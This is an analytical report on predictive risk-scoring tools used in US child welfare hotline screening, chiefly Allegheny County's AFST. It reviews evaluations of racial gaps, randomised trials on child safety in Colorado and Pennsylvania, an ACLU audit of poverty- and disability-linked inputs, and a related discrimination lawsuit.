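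From 2015 to 2019, the racial gap in removal rates fell by 1.8 percentage points among GPS referrals and by 0.1 points among CPS referrals. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute the 1.7-point difference, which is 48% of the initial 3.5-point gap, to the tool. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and its margin of error runs from a fall of about 3.5 points to no change.

A smaller removal gap could mean that fewer Black children were removed from home or that more white children were. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the tool mainly brought more white families at high risk of removal under investigation. Their evidence is that missed cases, which they define as referrals the county screened out that were followed by a removal within six months, fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children.

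Missed cases fell by about a third of a percentage point in each group, from 1.50% to 1.17% of white referrals and from 3.02% to 2.70% of Black referrals. The fall is smaller as a percentage for Black children because missed cases had been twice as common among them. The decrease is good for both groups, but it is weak evidence that the tool found more of the missed white children than of the missed Black children.

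### What the county's evaluators found

Before the AFST went live, the county awarded Stanford University a competitive contract to evaluate it, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The first evaluation compared about 31,000 children before the launch with about 34,000 after it. It left out August to November 2016, when the software gave no score unless it recognised one of the children, even if the county had long records on the parents.

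The evaluation gives a third estimate of the gap in investigations:

| Study | Counts | Period before | Period after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues | Children | 2015 to July 2016 | August 2016 to mid-2018 | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019 | Children | 2015 to July 2016 | December 2016 to May 2018 | 9.4 | 7.4 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Referrals | 2010 to July 2016 | August 2016 to September 2019 | 10.9 | 7.6 |

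The studies find nearly the same racial gap with the tool in use. They disagree mostly about the gap before it was introduced, partly because Rittenhouse and colleagues use data going back to 2010, while the other two studies use data starting after a change in state law at the end of 2014. Counting referrals rather than children also gives a family with five children the same weight as a family with one.

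The estimated gap also depends on how researchers clean the data. When Stapleton and colleagues switched to the county's new file, their estimate of the gap before the tool fell from 11.3 points to 7.8. In the Stanford data, the share of children whose race was unknown or neither Black nor white dropped from 12% to 7% after the launch. If staff became better at recording race, the measured gap could have changed without any change in their decisions.

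The choice of controls matters even more. When Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince adjusted for risk category, household make-up and neighbourhood poverty, among other things, the gap almost disappeared. Black children's rate was 1.3 points higher before the tool and 0.8 points lower after it, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. This suggests that staff treated similar families similarly. But if staff were quicker to investigate families from poor neighbourhoods, and more of those families were Black, the adjustment would hide that part of the gap.

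The tool's benefits were less equal. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince counted an investigation as accurate if the county then took further action or received another referral within 60 days. After adjustment, accuracy rose from 43.0% to 49.5% for white children and stayed at about 45.5% for Black children. Almost all of the extra accurate investigations, roughly 24 children a month, involved white children. Staff may still have been investigating Black children on weaker grounds, but average accuracy doesn't show how strong the evidence was in borderline cases, and a new referral depends on who calls the hotline.

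The evaluation found "no large or consistent differences" between racial groups in the tool's effects. Allegheny County's press release about the evaluation, *Impact Evaluation on Allegheny Family Screening Tool Released* (2019), announced a reduction in racial disparities.

The second evaluation, by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, compared the same 2015–16 period with the period from October 2019, when the updated tool was in use. This comparison was harder because more than three years separated the two periods and the pandemic began during the second. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince treated all referrals about a child within 14 days as one episode, adjusted for the pandemic, and used CPS referrals as a comparison. They found that racial differences had "generally narrowed", though differences in some later outcomes widened, and they could not separate the tool's effects from those of other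 policy changes.

The county's publications make the results sound stronger. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* reports that 32% of the gap in investigations and 100% of the gap in removals disappeared, but its notes show that neither reduction was statistically significant. It also cites other studies that it calls independent. These include the Colorado trial, which also found narrower racial gaps when teams could see a score, and the work by Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom built the tool.

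Some of the county's figures also come from an earlier version of that work. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* says that the AFST cut the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk referrals by 83%, from 10.6 points to 1.8. The published article gives 65%, from 9.2 to 3.2. For removals, the county reports a 73% reduction and the article 48%, but the county describes the gap among investigated referrals only, while the article covers all referrals. The June 2023 draft by Rittenhouse and colleagues also reported a smaller gap in case openings, a reduction the county puts at 91%, but the published article omits this result.

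### How much of the gap does risk explain?

A racial gap isn't necessarily unfair. Poverty makes maltreatment more likely, and if more Black children in the county are in danger at home, a careful agency would investigate more of them. Unwarranted disparity is the gap that remains between children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

Suppose a county receives 1,000 referrals about Black children and 1,000 about white children. If left at home, 100 of the Black children and 50 of the white children would suffer serious maltreatment. Staff investigate 80% of the children who would be maltreated in each group. They also investigate 50% of the other Black children and 40% of the other white children, so they screen in 530 Black children and 420 white children, a gap of 11 points. If they had investigated 40% of the other children in both groups, the gap would have been 2 points.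 Those 2 points reflect a real difference in danger, and the remaining 9 are unwarranted.

Nobody knows what would have happened at home to a child whom the county investigated. Rittenhouse and colleagues used a proxy for potential maltreatment: whether the child would be placed in foster care within six months if the county left the child at home. They could observe this for screened-out children but had to estimate it for the others. An exact estimate would require calls to reach screeners at random, which does not seem to happen in Allegheny, so they gave a range. Unwarranted disparity fell from between 8.8 and 10.4 points before the tool to between 6.2 and 7.2 points after it, and fell most among high-scoring referrals.

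These ranges are close to the raw gaps of 10.9 and 7.6 points, so by this measure differences in risk explain only a small part of the gap, with or without the tool. That means that even with the tool, staff screened in Black children more often than white children who faced the same danger.

The proxy could also understate the disparity. If courts remove Black children in circumstances where they would leave white children at home, the measure treats those Black children as in more danger and counts part of the bias as warranted. Rittenhouse and colleagues accept that removals may involve bias, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed it, so the comparison over time should still hold. They found similar results using later investigations as the proxy.

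### Equal rates can still be too high

A county can narrow a racial gap in investigations by investigating fewer Black families or more white ones. The high-risk default narrows it at least partly by increasing investigations of white families. These added investigations shrink the gap whether or not they help anyone.

Rittenhouse and colleagues found that investigations with no removal within six months fell from 42.8% to 41.2% of Black referrals and from 37.0% to 35.6% of white referrals. The racial gap therefore barely changed, from 5.8 points to 5.6. Some of these investigations may still have helped the family, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know the benefits and drawbacks of an investigation, or whether these differ by race. Without that knowledge, a study can show that the rates are converging but can't establish what the right rate would be.

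Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also pointed out in 2019 that a narrower gap in investigations could make things worse, because nobody knows the true rate of maltreatment in either group. If Black children faced much more danger, equal screen-in rates would mean that the county was missing more of the Black children who needed help.

Equal screen-in rates would also leave most of the disparity between Black families and others in the county in place, because overrides and defaults come after a call and don't directly affect whom people report. About 13.5% of Allegheny's residents are Black, but half of its referrals involve a Black child. If staff screened in every group at the same rate, the county would still investigate referrals involving Black children about six times as often, relative to population, as other referrals. At the present screen-in ratio of 1.16, it investigates them about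 seven times as often. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because the population share includes adults, and the county's children are likely to be more diverse.

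## Are children safer when workers see a score?

Children are probably safer when workers see a score, judging by two randomised trials. In Larimer County, Colorado, children had fewer hospital visits of kinds linked to abuse and neglect when screening teams could see a score. In Northampton County, Pennsylvania, giving supervisors a score reduced later referrals. Northampton's supervisors intervened more with high-scoring children, but Larimer's teams did not. The headline figure from Colorado is a 21% fall in hospital admissions for injuries, but the evidence is less firm than that figure suggests.

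### The Colorado trial

The Larimer trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. When a household was first reported during the trial, software randomly assigned its scores to be shown or hidden, and that assignment stayed the same for any later reports. Teams followed the same steps either way, and they usually noted the score when one was available. Grimon and Mills followed 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals.

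The researchers matched the children to statewide hospital records. Before the trial, they chose six kinds of visit that earlier research links to maltreatment. They started counting visits 30 days after the referral, because an investigator who finds an untreated condition may send the child to a doctor, and that visit would make the investigation look harmful.

| Hospital visits per 100 children | Score hidden | Score available | Change | *p* |
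|---|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 54.3 | 47.4 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 16.6 | 13.2 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | 12.1 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 7.9 | 4.5 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | 1.0 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 1.2 | 1.0 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six rates fell, but none of the falls is statistically significant at the 5% level. For injuries, the margin of error runs from a fall of 43% to a rise of 2%. One visit can count under several headings, so the six falls aren't separate pieces of evidence.

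Grimon and Mills put the six measures on a common scale and averaged them into a harm index, expressed in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely children differ. The index was 0.05 SD lower when the score was available (*p* = 0.046). For comparison, children whom the county removed from home during the trial had an index 0.46 SD higher than the rest. The researchers had registered the six measures in advance, but not a method of combining them. They tried several other methods, which gave *p*-values from 0.045 to 0.10.

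### A result that rests on a few children

Much of the improvement came from a small number of children with very bad outcomes. About 47 children make up the worst 1% on the harm index. Roughly 31 of them were among the 2,098 children whose scores were hidden, and 16 were among the 2,583 whose scores were available. Their values ran from 2.6 to 29 SD above average. A single child at 29 SD would add 0.014 SD to the hidden-score group's average, more than a quarter of the effect. When the researchers counted each kind of visit at most once per child, the index fell by 0.038 SD, within the margin of error.

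That makes the estimate fragile. But it is also most important for a screening tool to help these children, since most children with a hospital diagnosis of maltreatment were in the worst 1%.

The random assignment also went wrong twice. In the first few months the software overwrote some assignments, so Grimon and Mills dropped 238 children. A repair in March 2021 then caused two new problems. When a referral included children from both groups, the software made scores available for all of them, which switched 80 children out of the group whose scores were hidden. It also began drawing separately for each sibling if the records listed no mother, so three such siblings had a 1 in 8 chance of keeping their scores hidden instead of 1 in 2. Grimon and Mills therefore adjust for the number of siblings. If none of the 80 switched children would have had a relevant hospital visit, which is the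 least favourable assumption, the estimated fall is 0.041 SD and the *p*-value rises to 0.10.

Other checks support the result. For 11% of the children who should have had a score, the tool was temporarily unavailable, and these children fared no better than those whose scores were hidden. Children in both groups went to hospital about equally often overall, so the tool does not seem to have discouraged parents from seeking care.

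### Better choices, same number of investigations

Teams investigated about 30% of children whether or not they could see a score, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they saw the score. In an earlier draft of the paper, the researchers reported that teams who could see scores investigated high-scoring children slightly less often. They traced that result to 544 children whose referrals went to overflow meetings, where nobody opened the tool.

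A high score was not always a reason for another visit, because the county had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the year before their referral.

Teams chose different children to investigate when scores were available. The harm index of screened-out children was 0.06 SD lower with scores, though this difference is significant only at the 10% level. Children in the groups with and without scores faced the same dangers at the start, and nobody investigated those screened out, so a real difference would mean that teams with scores were screening out safer children. Investigators, who did not see the score, also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had scores, compared with 6% when teams did not.

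Better choices about whom to investigate could explain the whole improvement only if investigations protect children rather well. If the 70% of children whom teams screened out were 0.06 SD safer than before, the 30% they investigated must have faced about 0.14 SD more danger (0.06 × 70 ÷ 30). But the investigated children ended up with slightly less recorded harm, so the visits and any help that followed would have had to prevent roughly 0.17 SD more harm per child than before. That is a lot to expect, since it is over a third of the difference between removed children and the rest, although the margins of error around these figures are wide.

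Grimon and Mills think the score helped because it summarises a family's history, which saved teams from piecing it together from old records. Teams could then give more attention to the present allegation, which the model does not use, and to whether the family's situation had changed.

There is some support for this in the meeting notes, where mentions of siblings or custody rose from 59% to 63%, and words about time, such as "new" and "prior", rose from 65% to 69%. The score reduced later harm mainly in harder referrals, such as those that took at least 15 minutes or had signs of uncertainty in the notes. It made almost no difference in easier ones.

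These changes in wording are small, though, and a team might write "prior" just because it was discussing the score. The trial also can't separate the effect of the score's information from the effect of seeing any number, which would remind teams to think about family history. In Douglas County's filmed meetings, a high score sometimes led a team to revisit evidence it already had, but this changed the plan on only two referrals.

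### Black and low-income children in the trial

Without the score, teams investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than for other children. The gap was 13 points smaller when the score was available, but the margin of error is about 21 points either way. Only 170 children, or 3.6% of the sample, were Black.

The clearest change was among children with scores below the median. Teams without the score were far more likely to investigate Black children in this group than other children in it, and the gap nearly disappeared when teams could see the score. The change is statistically significant when the researchers split the children into two halves by score, but not in their preregistered analysis, which used the full 1-to-20 scale. Some of the subgroups compared had as few as 23 children. The finding is encouraging but too uncertain for a county with many Black families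 to rely on.

About 64% of the children came from families that received food stamps. When scores were hidden, these children had more recorded harm than other children, and the difference was about half as large when scores were available (*p* = 0.17). Differences by race, ethnicity and sex also shrank, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four groups together, but Grimon and Mills found that a software command had produced it by mishandling the test.

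### If the score had decided alone

The trial did not test decisions made by score alone, because state law requires some investigations and forbids others regardless of risk. Grimon and Mills instead used the children whose scores were hidden to calculate how such decisions might have turned out. They ranked these children by score and assumed that the county would investigate the top 30%, the same share that the teams investigated.

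Teams without the score investigated about 30% of children at every score level, so the two lists would have had few names in common. Out of 100 children, the numbers would be roughly:

| | Score would investigate | Score would not |
|---|---|---|
| Workers investigated | 9: use the recorded outcome | 21: assume the child would have been no worse off without a visit |
| Workers did not | 21: subtract an assumed benefit | 49: use the recorded outcome |

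For the 21 children whom only the score would have picked, the calculation replaces each child's recorded harm with

max(recorded harm − *R*, lowest possible harm)

where *R* is the benefit of an investigation, assumed to be the same for everyone. The lowest possible harm is that of a child with no relevant hospital visits.

If *R* is 0.5 SD and all 21 children gained that much, average harm would fall by about 0.1 SD, twice the improvement in the trial. But 57% of the children in the trial had no hospital visit of any kind after their referral, so they could not have improved on this measure. Grimon and Mills found that workers with the score did slightly better than the score alone when *R* was below 1 SD, and about equally well when it was larger. The difference is within the margin of error for all realistic values of *R*.

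The assumption about the 21 children whom only workers investigated strongly favors the score, because it treats those visits as useless. If the visits protected anyone, algorithm-only decisions would have had worse results than the calculation shows. However, assuming equal benefits may underestimate the score. A visit might spare a child with repeated hospital admissions far more than 1 SD of harm, and the trial's gains came largely from such children. The calculation suggests that the score alone probably wouldn't have done much better than workers using it, but it can't rule that out.

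Comparing which children workers and the score would choose for investigation requires fewer assumptions, because it doesn't depend on what a visit achieves. The score alone would have chosen significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without it. Gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income were smaller when workers saw the score than they would have been with the score alone, though some of these differences are imprecisely estimated.

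### If a high score had forced an investigation

A county could also leave most decisions to workers but require an investigation above some score. To see whether this would have helped, Grimon and Mills looked at the children such a rule would affect first, those with a score of 20 whom teams had screened out.

When scores were hidden, children who scored 20 but were not investigated later suffered harm almost 0.6 SD above the average for all children whose scores were hidden. Teams were missing some children in serious trouble, and a mandatory threshold might have caught them. When teams could see the scores, the figure was only 0.1 SD. They had not investigated more of the children who scored 20, but they seem to have chosen better which ones to investigate. A mandatory threshold would then mostly have added visits to families whose children were doing about as well as the average referred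 child.

This reasoning assumes that a child's later hospital visits show how much an investigation could have achieved. An investigation might do little for a child who is often in hospital, or a great deal for a neglected child who never goes there. The comparison also covers only screened-out children with the top score, and the drop from 0.6 to 0.1 is significant only at the 10% level (*p* = 0.07). The argument against a mandatory threshold is reasonable for Larimer County but not conclusive for Allegheny, where supervisors screened out many of the highest-risk referrals even after seeing the notice.

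### Northampton's supervisors intervened more

The Northampton trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Baron and colleagues found that access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for lower-risk ones. Later maltreatment referrals fell. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes.

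LehighValleyNews.com's *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports to investigate* describes how the county first used the tool, which estimates the chance that a child will be in out-of-home care within the next year, from about 1% for "very low" risk to 38% for "very high". Screeners did not see the score. Supervisors ran the tool on every referral that a screener wanted to close, and if the score was 8 or lower, they could close the referral without reading the file.

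Northampton's results may differ from Colorado's partly because the workers were making different decisions. Larimer's teams decided whether to investigate, which depends heavily on what the caller alleges. Northampton's supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, and a long-term risk score is more relevant to that decision.

The extra placements make the fall in referrals harder to interpret. Teachers and neighbours have less reason to report parents whose child is in foster care, so some referrals would stop even if the parents had not changed. Services could increase referrals, because they bring families into contact with professionals who must report suspected abuse. A fall in referrals among families who kept their children would be stronger evidence that children were safer than a fall among families whose children were removed.

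Placements also have a downside that Larimer's teams avoided. If Northampton's supervisors removed children who were in real danger, the extra placements may be the tool's greatest benefit. But the increase alone can't show that those children were in danger, because removing more high-scoring children also makes the model look more accurate.

### Three less conclusive studies

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2022) ran the trial in Douglas County, Colorado. According to Grimon and Mills, team discussions were slightly shorter and investigation rates changed somewhat, but the trial had too little statistical power to detect effects on what happened to children later. The pandemic also disrupted the trial. The researchers assigned scores by team and day, so a family reported twice could be in both groups, which made the comparison less clear.

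If workers saw a score on a later referral for half the families who first went without one, the difference in exposure between the groups would halve, and any measurable effect would shrink by roughly half. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many families. Larimer avoided this problem by fixing each household's assignment at the start.

Haim and Vaithianathan had far more data, about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, each of one person on one referral. Lacking random assignment, they set the county's morning meetings, which had the score, against its afternoon ones:

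effect = (change in morning decisions) − (change in afternoon decisions)

This works if the two would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Morning teams investigated fewer low-risk referrals and more often sent the families they screened in to the less intrusive of two tracks. The effects were small and faded with time. The study estimated the tool's effect on decisions, so it can't show whether children were safer, but the fading suggests that the gains counties see in a trial may not last. In Larimer, too, the children who entered the trial last showed no benefit, though there was little time left to record their hospital visits.

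The broadest study, *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann 2024), is also the least encouraging. It matched more than a million investigations from before and after 121 counties in eight states adopted predictive tools. The counties used these tools during investigations, after screening. The most common tool flags a child whose estimated chance of another maltreatment finding within a year is above 50%. The caseworker then reviews the case in depth, and a supervisor checks it separately.

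Confirmed maltreatment fell by about 1% overall. It fell among Black and Hispanic children and did not change significantly among white children, but it rose among high-risk and poor children. Such tools are meant to prevent repeat maltreatment, but children were no less likely to have maltreatment confirmed again later. Results also varied between counties. Haim and Vaithianathan cite similar work by Parker and colleagues (2022), who found that tools increased investigations of poorer families in some counties of one state and narrowed disparities in others.

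Eiermann's results do not contradict the two trials. A tool that prompts a second look during an investigation may work differently from one that helps choose whom to investigate. States also usually decide when their counties adopt a tool, so other reforms made at the same time could affect a before-and-after comparison. But the study is a good reason to doubt that installing a predictive tool always makes children safer.

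### Hospital visits, new referrals or removals?

Whether children in Larimer were safer depends on which records are used. Hospital records showed less harm when workers had the score. But the share of children with a new referral fell only from 61% without the score to about 59% with it, and the share removed from home rose from 3.5% to 3.8%. Neither of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero.

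Removals were so rare that the trial had only about a one in five chance of detecting a 15% change in them. It is also unclear whether more or fewer removals would be a good sign, because better screening might bring more endangered children into care at first and prevent crises later.

The result for new referrals is harder to dismiss. Grimon and Mills argue that referrals are a noisy measure of harm because they depend on who sees the child and decides to call. They point out that referrals from the police, who are relatively reliable reporters, fell by 12.5%, while referrals from school staff rose by 7.6%. But both changes could easily be due to chance. It is just as possible that the tool did less for children's safety than the hospital records suggest.

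The same doubt applies to Northampton, where the fall in referrals is the main evidence of safety, and to Allegheny. When Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince evaluated the AFST in 2019, they counted a decision to screen a child out as accurate if nobody made another referral within two months, so the decision would count as accurate even if nobody had seen the child in that time.

Hospital records do not depend on anyone calling the hotline. In Larimer they also came from across the state, so families that moved to another Colorado county stayed in the data. But most injuries have nothing to do with abuse, and neglect often doesn't lead to a hospital visit. About three quarters of Larimer's referrals involved neglect. Avoidable emergency visits, the measure most closely tied to poor supervision, fell by 12%, which could easily be due to chance.

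Deaths matter most, but they are too rare for trials of this size to show an effect. Brodsky (2026), in *Recognize*, a report that argues for wider use of predictive models, says only that Los Angeles County's tool was "associated with" 23% fewer deaths and near-deaths. This figure is much weaker evidence than the trials because it comes from a county slide presentation and rare events can swing that much between years for other reasons.

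### Who built the tools and who tested them

The Centre for Social Data Analytics (CSDA) at Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand built the tools in all three trials, so the trials test one family of models in different offices. A weakness common to those models could affect all three trials. CSDA's leader, Rhema Vaithianathan, also helped build the AFST.

Other researchers ran the evaluations. The Princeton Center for Health and Wellbeing funded the Larimer study, although CSDA supplied the scores and random assignments. CSDA's *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019) called the trial there independent. The field is small, however. Baron, an economist at Duke University, lists a separate paper with Christopher Mills, who worked on the Larimer study, and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who also helped develop the AFST. The western county study has the closest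 tie to the developers, since Vaithianathan is one of its two authors. Stanford Law School partly funded it.

These connections matter less where the evaluators had little room to choose their results. The six hospital measures in Larimer came from outside the agency, and the researchers named them before the trial. They chose the combined index afterwards, and that index is the statistically significant result.

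## Do screeners correct for poverty and disability in the scores?

Some of Allegheny County's screeners try to correct scores that they think poverty has inflated, but no study shows that they succeed. The AFST has no record of a family's income, but at various times it has used records of welfare benefits, disability income and treatment paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. These records can act as proxies for poverty and disability. Similar help that families pay for privately does not appear in them, so the model has less data about those families.

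The American political scientist Virginia Eubanks made this complaint early on, charging in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that such tools profile the poor. According to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), she argues that the tools oversample poor families and are fundamentally flawed. The county replied in January 2018 that her account had "numerous inaccuracies".

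### Two mothers, one record

Suppose a school reports two families for the same reason. Both mothers have been treated for depression, and the families differ only in who paid for the treatment. Medicaid paid for the first mother's, so the county has a record of it. An employer's insurance paid for the second mother's, so the county has no record.

Say that, whoever paid, courts remove 20% of referred children whose mothers have had such treatment and 10% of other referred children. Say also that one in five mothers without a treatment record has in fact had private treatment. The model can't tell these mothers from the rest, so it learns the average for everyone without a record:

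0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%

The model therefore estimates a 20% chance of removal for the first mother's child and 12% for the second's, although the true chance is 20% for both. If those estimates give the first family a score of 18 and the second a score of 15, only the first gets the high-risk notice, which makes investigation the default.

The error here is that the second family's score is too low. Taking treatment records out of the model would give both families the same score, but it would be too low for both. Suppose instead that treated mothers are no more dangerous, but investigators and courts are more willing to remove their children. Then the first family's score is too high as a measure of danger, even though it predicts removal correctly. The county's data would look the same in either case, so a screener couldn't tell from the records which score to correct.

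### What the audit tested

The most detailed study of these inputs is *The Devil is in the Details* (Gerchick and colleagues, 2023), an audit by researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a legal advocacy group, and the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group. The county gave the researchers referral records from 2010 to 2014 with about 800 variables, the model's weights, and three months of data from early 2021. They focused on the version of the model used in 2021.

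That version had three inputs from public behavioural health services, which mainly treat mental illness and substance abuse: whether the alleged victim had any record there, whether the alleged perpetrator did, and how many days had passed since a parent's last contact. The researchers found several people who matched on every input except the alleged perpetrator's record. Those with the record scored between 0 and 3 points higher. These examples don't show the average difference, but three points can move a family from 15, which has no default, to 18, which brings a high-risk notice.

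Other inputs record whether someone was *ever* in a system. A parent who once spent a night in the county jail keeps that mark for life, even if no conviction followed. Enrolling in Medicaid was enough to count as eligible for benefits, whether or not the family used it. Among households referred between 2010 and 2014, these marks were common:

| Someone in the household had ever been | Black households | Other households |
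|---|---|---|
| On juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| In the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Eligible for public benefits | 97% | 80% |

Most referred families had a benefits record, so having one hardly set a family apart. Non-Black households were nearly seven times as likely as Black households to have no record. An input like this mostly separates a smaller, better-off group from everyone else.

To find out what the inputs added, the researchers refitted the model without them. Dropping all the "ever" inputs lowered the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737, which means about two more wrongly ranked pairs of children in every 1,000. Dropping only the juvenile probation records had the same effect, and dropping the behavioural health records lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

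The gain in fairness was also modest. For referrals with records on five or more people, the high-risk rule would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others, a gap of 17.4 points. Removing the "ever" inputs would barely reduce accuracy, but it would narrow this gap only to 15.6 points, probably because the remaining inputs, such as earlier referrals, carry much of the same information. The change would matter more to some of the families with these records. Without juvenile probation records, the share of families with such a record who were labelled high risk fell by more than 10%.

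### One child's score for the whole household

The effect of these records also depends on how the tool combines scores. If one person in five had a record, and people's records were unrelated, a household of two would have a 36% chance of including someone with a record, and a household of five would have a 67% chance.

The ACLU's researchers give the example of three children aged 5, 10 and 15, with scores of 5, 10 and 18. The county lists only the five-year-old as the alleged victim. Because the tool uses the highest score, the screener sees a high-risk notice instead of the five-year-old's score of 5, with no indication of which child caused it. The 15-year-old's score might be high because of a juvenile probation record that has nothing to do with the call. The county does have a reason to consider all three children, since its policy of assessing every child on a referral is older than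 the tool.

When each household is assigned its highest score, the high-risk rule covers 33% of Black households and 20% of others. Household size doesn't explain the difference, because Black households also scored higher than other households with the same number of children.

These figures come from applying the model to referrals made before the AFST existed, so they show whom the tool would have flagged but not whom staff would have investigated. The audit also compares households by race rather than income, so it doesn't measure how far poverty raises a score. The ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families in This Pennsylvania County* says that neither the county nor the developers responded when the researchers sent them the analysis.

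### The case for keeping the inputs

The county defended its use of disability data to the Associated Press, saying that the data is "predictive of the outcomes" and that disabled parents "may also have a need for additional supports and services" (Ho and Burke, 2023, *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare could have the potential for discrimination*).

The audit found that behavioural health records predict removal but add very little to a model that already has hundreds of other inputs. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services agreed with its outside ethicists that there would be "significant ethical issues" in not using the most accurate measure of risk. That is a good argument for using an accurate model, but a weak one for keeping records that barely improve it. However, the AUC is an average over all children, so dropping the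 records could harm predictions more for the minority of families who have them.

The model also has a problem because it predicts removal, not harm. Traci LaLiberte, an expert on child welfare and disability at the University of Minnesota, told the AP that there was no evidence that disabled people harm their children at higher rates. Yet a 2012 federal report found that parents with psychiatric or intellectual disabilities lost custody as much as 80% of the time, according to *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*, an AP story republished by Youth Today. If prejudice led to some of those removals, a disability record could predict removal well without indicating danger.

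The county's point about needing support justifies offering a family help, but the AFST helps decide whether to investigate the family. The county has a stronger case for disabled children. It told the AP that it had counted Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal benefit for disabled adults and children, partly because disabled children are more likely to suffer abuse or neglect.

Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the AFST's developers, told the ABA Journal (*Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*) that she knew of no child welfare risk assessment, computerised or manual, that ignores parents' mental health and substance use. Minnesota's points-based form, for example, includes the caregiver's mental health. But a worker filling in a form can ask every family about it, however they paid for treatment, while the AFST counts only what public services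 have recorded.

One way to even this out is to collect more data. The Pulitzer Center's *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) reported that the county was considering adding private insurance records to learn more about middle- and upper-income families. In the example of the two mothers, this would correct the second family's score, but the county would have to obtain medical records of people who had never used a public service. It could also make more parents worry about being watched. Robin Frank, a family lawyer in Pittsburgh, said clients had already asked her whether the system was watching them because they had used public assistance. Parents may avoid treatment if they believe it raises their score.

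### The Hackneys and the Justice Department

In autumn 2021 Andrew and Lauren Hackney's baby daughter began refusing her bottle. They took her to hospital on a paediatrician's advice, and doctors found she was dehydrated and malnourished. That November Allegheny County placed her in foster care. Ward (2024) reports in *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby* that both parents have intellectual or cognitive disabilities.

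Frank, who represented Andrew Hackney, filed a civil rights complaint in October 2022, one of several about the AFST that autumn. In January 2023 the AP reported that the US Justice Department was looking into whether the tool discriminated against disabled people. Frank says the department formally opened an investigation the following month.

No result of the investigation was public by April 2026, when NCCPR (2026), a group that campaigns against unnecessary removals of children, wrote that it did not know whether the investigation was continuing and doubted that it was. Bloomberg Law's *Civil Rights Group Probes Depleted DOJ Oversight of Local Police* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division has lost about 75% of its career lawyers since President Trump returned to office, which makes it plausible, though not certain, that the investigation has lapsed. The department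 did complete a disability case against another child welfare agency. Its *Arizona Department of Child Safety* sets out findings from December 2024, including a failure to provide interpreters and simplified information for parents who needed them.

The Hackneys also sued the county and several caseworkers and supervisors in February 2024. WPXI's *Couple files lawsuit, alleges CYF took their daughter because they are intellectually disabled* lists claims of disability discrimination, conspiracy and due process violations. NCCPR reports that a federal judge has refused to dismiss the case, though that ruling does not establish that the claims are true.

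NCCPR expects the AFST to be, in effect, on trial too, because Frank says a caseworker told the Hackneys, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk", though under county policy caseworkers never see the score. The Hackneys haven't seen their score either, so they can't tell whether it was high or what raised it. The version in use that July counted any record of public behavioural health treatment, so Lauren Hackney's anxiety treatment could have added points if a public service had provided it.

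The disabilities could have influenced the decision even without a score. According to the lawsuit, the hotline report stated, "Both parents and the aunt who lives in the household have intellectual disabilities", and alleged that they did not understand how often the baby needed feeding. A screener who hears this and then sees a high score may take the score as separate confirmation, even though the report and the score both partly reflect the same disabilities. Discretion offers little protection here, because a screener who shares the caller's assumptions about disabled parents has no reason to correct the score.

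### Inputs that come and go

The county has removed some of the disputed inputs, but not always permanently. The first version of the AFST used diagnoses of mental and behavioural disorders as well as benefits records. The second version dropped most of these inputs because the data had changed, not out of concern for fairness. In 2023 the county told the AP it had sometimes removed data related to disability, but the ACLU's researchers found that the version then in use included diagnoses again.

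The developers left criminal history and postcodes out of the Los Angeles County model to address residents' concerns about racial bias, but they kept such data in Allegheny's. A county can therefore reduce its reliance on proxies when it designs the model, without depending on screeners to notice them in each referral.

### What a screener would need to know

To correct a score, a screener has to know which records raised it and by how much, and the AFST shows neither. Bruce Noel, who oversees the screeners, told the AP that families involved with public systems would score higher than white middle-class families with less involvement. Staff who know this can tell which way the scores may be skewed, but not by how many points.

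Some screeners have tried to correct for poverty by disregarding a high score when they thought the family's socioeconomic status was the main reason for it, according to earlier interviews that the ACLU's researchers cite. This involves a lot of guesswork, and screeners who wrongly thought that benefits still counted toward the score may have been correcting for a factor it no longer included.

Scores that are too low because treatment was private are harder to correct. Staff could look up the facts that the software fault left out, but the second mother's treatment is not in any file they can open. Unless the caller mentions it, the screener has no reason to think her score is too low.

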